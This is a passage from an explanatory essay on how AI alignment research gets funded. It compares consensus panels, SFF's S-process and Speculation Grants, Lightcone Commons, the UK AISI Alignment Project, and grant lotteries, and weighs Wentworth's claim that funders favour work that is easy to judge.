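The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and makes much smaller grants, often to individuals. In its spring 2019 round, its managers combined independent voting with discussion aimed at consensus, according to *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019). Independent votes record what each manager thinks before hearing the others. That matters because, in the experiment described earlier, evaluators lowered their scores after criticism more readily than they raised them after praise, so discussion alone might lead managers to reject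 a proposal like B.

Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that from January 2022 to April 2023 the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, an average of about $37,000. It accepted 50% of the applications that its managers considered and 37.4% of all applications, so it must have turned away about a quarter without full consideration. Its median response time was 29 days.

Disagreement matters less when grants are small, since a manager with doubts can accept a $37,000 gamble more easily than a $2 million one. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which has the same head, presents its tolerance for risk as a strength. In *Our grantmaking process*, it compares itself to a venture capital firm that expects most of its investments to fail and a few to pay for the rest. But managers who seek consensus will tend to pick proposals that nobody objects to, which works against this approach.

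### Letting each evaluator spend

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) does not ask its evaluators to agree. It recommends grants mostly on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, using a procedure called the S-process. ("S" stands for simulation.) It calls the evaluators *recommenders*, and the procedure works roughly as follows:

1. Each recommender states how much the first dollar would be worth to each applicant, and at what amount another dollar would be worth nothing. Software draws a falling curve between the two points.
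2. The recommenders meet and discuss the applications. Survival and Flourishing Fund has them choose the topics by approval voting, in which each person can vote for as many as they like. They can revise their curves until the last meeting ends.
3. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much it is worth to let each of them direct the next dollar.
4. The software hands out the money in small slices. Each slice goes to the recommender whom Tallinn values most at that point, and then to the applicant whom that recommender values most. Both values fall, and the software moves on to the next slice.
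5. Tallinn makes final adjustments.

Suppose five recommenders each direct $100,000 and are choosing between a theory group and a group that tests current AI models. One recommender values a dollar given to the theory group at 9 and a dollar given to the testing group at 4. The other four value them at 0 and 6. For simplicity, assume these values stay the same as the groups receive more money. Each recommender funds their own favourite, so the theory group gets $100,000 and the testing group gets $400,000. If the software averaged the five opinions first, the values would be 1.8 for the theory group and 5.6 for the testing group, which would then get the whole $500,000.

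Giving recommenders a budget differs from funding any project that receives a single score of 5. An evaluator can give any number of 5s, but a recommender who funds one project has less money left for the others. A limited budget restrains a recommender's enthusiasm, although they can still spend all of it on a mistake.

In its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund states that its system favours things "that at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over things that all of them are excited to fund. Recommenders can publicly object to a grant but can't stop it. The fund also added a simulated participant, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, whose opinions were the average of the other Recommenders' and which directed only $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended in the round.

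Six people took part in the main track and three each in the tracks on freedom and fairness. SFF expected the Freedom Track to recommend $2 million to $4 million, but its three members recommended $13.99 million, nearly as much as all six in the main track. Funding therefore depends heavily on whom Tallinn picks and how much he trusts each of them.

The table shows how much funding agent foundations and closely related theory received, in thousands of dollars. It includes MIRI for comparison, since MIRI now works mostly on policy and communication. None of these recipients got anything from the Fairness Track.

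| Recipient | Main Track | Freedom Track | Synthetic mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Foundations Field Network (two grants) | 43 | 161 | 40 | 244 |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory | 47 | 71 | 22 | 140 |
| Eisenstat Research Program | 251 | 195 | 147 | 593 |
| David Lorell | 80 | 110 | 40 | 230 |
| James Payor | 105 | 34 | 63 | 202 |
| John Wentworth | 108 | 120 | 30 | 258 |
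| MIRI | 46 | 1,561 | 0 | 1,607 |

The theorists received $1.67 million, about 5% of the round. Each got money from both the Main Track and the Freedom Track, and so from at least two recommenders. The synthetic mean supplied about 21% of their money, compared with about 10% for the round as a whole. MIRI's support was much more concentrated, with 97% of it from the Freedom Track.

The zero in MIRI's row doesn't prove that the average recommender thought little of it. Once the Freedom Track had paid for most of what MIRI could use, other recommenders would have seen less value in giving it more money. A sympathetic funder also chose the recommenders, who included Soares in the main track, so the averages are weak evidence of what alignment researchers in general would have recommended.

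Recommenders now have little time for each application. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has taken part four times, describes the 2026 round in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026). Recommenders had more than 200 applications and an official allowance of 30 hours, or about nine minutes for each application. Mowshowitz has always spent longer, sometimes several times as long, and still felt short of time. A recommender can recognise a familiar agenda in nine minutes but can't learn an unfamiliar one. The rule therefore can't protect a proposal unless at least one recommender already understands it or has time to learn it.

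The Survival and Flourishing Fund tells applicants that its recommenders change each round, so people who reapply will probably face evaluators with different opinions.

### One person who can say yes

Some arrangements go further and let one person fund a project without asking anyone else. People in the field call this *regranting* because a donor gives someone a budget to grant to others.

SFF uses a version of it to screen applications for its rounds. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses trusted individuals, called speculators, who approve early grants during the six to eight months the main process takes. Only applications with one of these Speculation Grants are guaranteed consideration in the main round. Recommenders can add others but rarely do, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant.

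Early grants mattered a good deal to the theorists. Wentworth had been awarded $200,000 before the 2025 recommenders settled on a total of $258,000. Payor had been awarded $210,000, slightly more than the recommenders later favored, and SFF let the larger sum stand. So approval from speculators brings money sooner and puts an agenda before every recommender. An agenda that interests no speculator will probably never reach the recommenders.

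In 2026 Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, opened a version of the S-process to other donors. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) announced a first round of about $15 million to $25 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, planned to contribute about $5 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund about $2 million. Lightcone Commons has since decided its grants.

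Donors on the platform rank projects, evaluators or both. When two donors want to fund the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. If one would pay for the first $100,000 and the other for the first $150,000, they split the first $100,000 and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000. Nobody can veto anyone else's grant. Evaluators can recommend organisations that never applied.

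Donors can also appoint *direct grantors*, who make grants immediately and on their own. If a grantor gives a project $10,000 and the project wins money in the next round, the first $10,000 of that award goes back into the grantor's budget. Grantors can therefore keep making grants as long as others later value the projects they back, and otherwise run out of money. Habryka recommends that donors soften this by partly repaying grantors for grants that nearly succeeded and by giving larger budgets to grantors whose choices turned out well.

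Combining a lone judgement with a later check is sensible, but when most people reject an agenda's premises, the check applies the majority's premises again. A grantor who keeps funding such work will lose the money unless somebody with a larger budget shares the view. The fees create a similar pressure. Evaluators earn 2% of the money that donors direct through them, or $20,000 on $1 million, so they have a reason to recommend projects whose value they can explain to a busy donor.

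Lightcone Commons doesn't require an evaluator to judge every application. Mowshowitz plans to ignore those outside his main interests. An evaluator who finds agent foundations incomprehensible can skip it without lowering its score. But the theorists still need someone to support their work, and MIRI's leaders may not help much. Yudkowsky and Soares both agreed to be evaluators, but both had already lost hope that agent foundations would produce results in time.

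Habryka suggests that a donor who doesn't trust an evaluator should spend about 10 hours reading what the evaluators have written, or about 50 hours if they want to choose projects directly. Dewey spent about 100 hours on a single agenda and misunderstood parts of it until halfway through.

### Panels and public money

In 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, distributed $6 million from Elon Musk through an early open competition for alignment research. Its panel chose 37 projects, including Fallenstein's at MIRI, from nearly 300 applicants. Open Philanthropy sent representatives to the panel's meeting and added $1,186,000 to fund more of the strongest proposals.

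In *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), Open Philanthropy praised the panel for following the quality of proposals without unduly favouring either mainstream academics or people already working on AI safety. Open Philanthropy had paid for part of the programme and disclosed that its staff had social ties to several applicants, so it was not a neutral judge. But it did report problems. The institute had polled its reviewers on how many first-round proposals were of high quality, and the result led Open Philanthropy to expect significantly more very strong proposals than it found.

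A minor budget rule also affected which research got money. The institute told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Nobody had voted against deep learning, but Open Philanthropy thought the low budgets might have led some strong applicants to withdraw and might partly explain why the field was under-represented. Such a rule probably suits theorists, who need little equipment.

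The UK's Alignment Project is much larger. Its first round drew applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI. About 13% of applicants reached the shortlist of 101, and 60 of those (about 59%) won grants. UK AISI's staff worked with the shortlisted applicants on their plans, budgets and "theory of change", meaning the steps by which the research is supposed to make AI safer, before the expert reviewers and the moderation board assessed the full proposals.

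This help could prevent many mismatched judgements, because a mathematician who has never had to explain why anyone should want a theorem can do so before the experts read the proposal. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's reviewers had one sentence about MIRI's purpose, and MIRI had no chance to improve it. But UK AISI offered the help only to applicants it had already shortlisted, so anyone whose purpose was unclear on first reading would have been among the roughly 700 who got none.

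The awards include mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, which does not suggest a bias towards quick experiments. In one project, economists including Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris will study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, and how designers might choose what a system remembers or forgets. Another, led by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, will test a training method that reaches its solutions with known probabilities, which might make the behaviour of trained systems easier to predict.

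UK AISI does not explain how its board weighs reviewers who disagree, so it is unclear whether a proposal like B would have beaten one like A. The institute planned to open a second round in the summer of 2026.

### Lotteries and champions outside AI

Funders in other fields have tried two ways of relying less on average scores. One is a partial lottery, in which reviewers reject the weak proposals and sometimes choose the very best for funding, and the funder draws the other winners at random from the rest. Supporters argue that reviewers can't reliably rank good proposals, as the analysis of NIH scores described earlier suggests.

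The Health Research Council of New Zealand began using a lottery in 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional medical research. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020) surveyed applicants and received 126 replies, a response rate of 39%. Of those who replied, 63% thought a lottery was acceptable for these grants and 25% did not, but only 40% supported one for other kinds of grant. Support was higher among winners, and most respondents said they had spent as much time on their proposals as they otherwise would have. The survey did not test whether the lottery picked better research.

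A lottery avoids false precision near the cut-off, but it doesn't correct misjudgements that most evaluators share. It therefore helps an unfamiliar agenda only if the agenda's low score comes from noise in the reviews. In the example of A and B, a lottery among all proposals averaging between 2.5 and 3.5 would give both a chance. But if four of the five evaluators had misread B and given it a 1, its average would have been 1.8, and it would not have entered the draw.

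The other method is to let a single reviewer get a proposal funded. In its Villum Experiment programme, the Villum Foundation in Denmark hides applicants' names from reviewers and lets each reviewer choose one proposal to be funded even if the others disagree. Allowing only one choice each limits how many grants can depend on a single reviewer's enthusiasm, much as budgets do in the S-process. To find out whether these reviewers choose well, a funder would have to compare the later results of their picks with those of proposals the panel agreed on, which might take a decade for basic alignment research.

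Champions suit alignment better than lotteries do, because many disagreements in this field are about premises. Unlike a random draw, a reviewer who shares an agenda's premises can identify its best proposal. But champions will also rescue bad work they agree with, as Mahoney's experiment with sympathetic referees suggests. A funder could ask each champion to state the strongest objection to the proposal and answer it in writing. This would take little effort and would show whether the champion had noticed the objection.

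### Do funders prefer work that is easy to judge?

John Wentworth, who appears in the table of SFF grants, made the best-known version of this complaint in his 2024 postmortem, *The Field of AI Alignment*. He compared most alignment researchers to someone looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. In his view, they work on problems where progress is easy rather than those that humanity's survival probably depends on. He attributed much of this to selection, because newcomers who choose tractable problems soon have something to show, while those who attempt the hard ones often don't. He proposed recruiting people with enough technical skill to make progress on the hard problems.

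Selection of this kind can happen even if no funder prefers easy work. Suppose that a year's work produces a clear result 80% of the time on an easy problem and 10% of the time on a hard one, and that funders renew one-year grants only after a clear result. After three years, 51% of the people on easy problems would still have funding, compared with 0.1% of those on hard ones. If funders instead gave three-year grants and required one clear result by the end, they would renew 99% of the grants for easy problems and 27% of those for hard ones. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the length of a grant may matter more than funders' preferences.

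Some of the evidence fits Wentworth's complaint. In 2016 Open Philanthropy told MIRI that it would probably want a case that was easier to evaluate before giving more. Demski went more than a month without finding funding after leaving MIRI. Mowshowitz expects this to get worse as employees of Anthropic and OpenAI become rich enough to give away large sums, because busy new donors will default to "legible, safe choices" and miss small or strange opportunities. He was recruiting donors to an alternative when he made this forecast, but his reasoning doesn't depend on his interest in it.

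Other evidence points the other way. SFF gave money to Wentworth and several other theorists, and the synthetic mean was more favourable to them than to the average recipient. UK AISI chose a good deal of theory. In Open Philanthropy's early years, Toner wrote that it did not require a strong track record or demonstrable evidence, and it later gave MIRI several million dollars for research that Open Philanthropy's advisers mostly doubted. But three of these examples come from two private donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz. If either changed their priorities, theorists' position could change quickly.

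In an online discussion about funding this kind of research, one participant argued that grantmakers mainly lack good proposals, not the will to fund them. They still wanted Open Philanthropy to give more aggressively, and thought that recent limits on what it could fund would discourage applicants even in areas not directly affected. Another replied that nobody was asking for proposals that Yudkowsky, Soares or Wentworth would approve of, so nobody had a reason to write them. Both can be right, since a shortage of proposals could arise because researchers had learned that funders wouldn't want them or because few people had good ideas.

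The second participant suggested a way to extend such judgements to many more proposals. A grantmaker would run a prediction market on whether these three researchers would approve of each project, and fund the projects with the highest odds. The researchers would then judge a random sample to settle the bets on those projects, and bets on the rest would be cancelled. The first participant doubted that a public market would add much information, and preferred forecasts from grantmakers who know the field. These grantmakers could practise on finished research, because they would learn very little if they had to wait a year or more for each verdict. The scheme would only reproduce the three researchers' opinions. It would reduce mismatched judgements of work that shares their premises, but everyone else would face the same problem that MIRI had with Open Philanthropy's reviewers.

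The dispute about funders' preferences is partly a dispute about frameworks. Wentworth's streetlight comparison holds only if the important problems lie outside the work that is easy to check. Shah and colleagues expect AI to improve gradually and early failures to be visible. Anyone who agrees can answer that tests on current models are cheap, informative and aimed at the right problems, so preferring checkable work is good judgement. Wentworth thinks such work mostly misses the important problems, so on his view a funder who prefers it is choosing convenience.

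Funders could learn from these disagreements without settling which side is right. For each proposal, they could have the applicant confirm a summary, then record how clear the case was and how valuable the work would be if its premises held. If unclear proposals did badly even when evaluators rated their potential value highly, Wentworth would have a strong case against the funders. If they did badly only when that rating was low, the evaluators' doubts about the research itself would be the better explanation.
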